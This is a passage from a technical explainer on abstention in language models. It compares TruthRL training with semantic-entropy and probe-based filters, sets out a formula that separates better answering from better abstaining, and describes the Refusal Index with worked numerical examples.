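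TruthRL is a stronger competitor. At its default reward, it beat semantic entropy on the original model in eight of the nine cases, by more than 4 points on average. The filters caught up only after the model was trained for accuracy. The probe then had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. The probe led by 5 points on Qwen3-8B, the only model with built-in thinking, but TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models.

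### Answering better or abstaining better

A trained model can have lower risk because it gets more questions right or because it abstains on the right ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. If c is coverage and r₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything, then

risk = r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c

A, for answering, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. D, for distinguishing, is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

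In the invented results for 100 questions, the original risk was 0.40 and coverage was 0.65. Training corrected 4 answers and made 2 correct ones wrong, so A is (4 − 2)/65, or 0.03. Of the 35 abstentions, 25 avoided errors, so D is 0.71. The formula gives 0.62 − 0.03 − 0.38, or about 0.20, which matches the risk found earlier.

For TruthRL at its default reward, A averaged 5.1% and D averaged 84.3%. A filter can't change the answers, so its A is zero, but a filter using semantic entropy had a D of 84.6% at the same coverage. TruthRL's advantage over this filter therefore came from better answers, and it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. This comparison depends heavily on the filter's score. With the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the filter's D was only 59.5%, and TruthRL would have seemed much better at choosing which questions to decline.

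Like the earlier counts of avoided errors, D is an approximation, because it judges TruthRL's abstentions by the original model's answers.

Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but it often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. The probe was less affected because the researchers trained a new one on the changed model.

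### What a filter costs

Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers to every user question and comparing their meanings. Labelling by sampled accuracy also takes about ten answers per question, but only for the training questions, and only once, before training. A probe adds almost no computation per question, but it needs graded answers to train on and access to the model's activations, which outside developers don't have for many commercial models.

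A cut-off on a confidence score doesn't automatically correspond to a particular penalty for errors either. The developer can't tell from an entropy of 0.61 how likely the answer is to be right, and so has to choose the cut-off using questions with known answers. A probe outputs a probability, and if it is well calibrated, the developer can directly apply the threshold calculated from the penalty for errors.

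The comparison covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and short factual questions asked without supporting documents. Each probe was trained on the dataset that supplied its test questions. It is not yet known how well a probe would do on a new kind of question, where abstention training has its own difficulties.

A developer can also filter the answers of a model trained to abstain. With Qwen3-8B, TruthRL plus a probe sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model plus a probe at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA. But the filter can only remove answers, so loosening it for a user who accepts more risk won't produce answers to questions the model declined.

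### A score that ignores how often a model refuses

Comparing models at the same coverage requires a confidence score for at least one of them. The Refusal Index, from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (ICLR 2026), requires only the replies. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if it refuses at random, regardless of how often.

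Estimating the index takes two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second a new prompt tells it to answer the ones it refused. The researchers then assume that a refusal occurs when one hidden, normally distributed quantity passes a cut-off, and an error occurs when another does. They find the correlation ρ between the two quantities that best fits the counts, and calculate the index as (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

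Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions and gets 13 wrong, then gets 25 of the other 35 wrong when it has to answer them. The best-fitting ρ is about 0.72, which gives an index of about 0.70.

The researchers used four prompts, from permissive to cautious, to vary how often five models refused to answer. The index varied by 9% of its average value, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 39% for the refusal rate. For Gemma-3-12B, the index varied more, by 23%. Cautious prompts made the models refuse more and raised the accuracy of their answers, but did not consistently raise the index. This suggests that the prompts changed the models' thresholds for refusing without improving how well their refusals matched the questions they would get wrong.

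Across 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and the two Claude models tested scored highest. But the index ranked models less consistently across tests than plain accuracy did, and it did better in this comparison only after the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from every score.

For abstention training, the index could show whether a higher threshold makes a model better at choosing which questions to refuse or just makes it refuse more. The second pass would be harder with a model trained to say "I don't know", which may keep saying it when told to answer. The index also ignores the refusal rate by design, so a model with an excellent score can still refuse far too often for its users.
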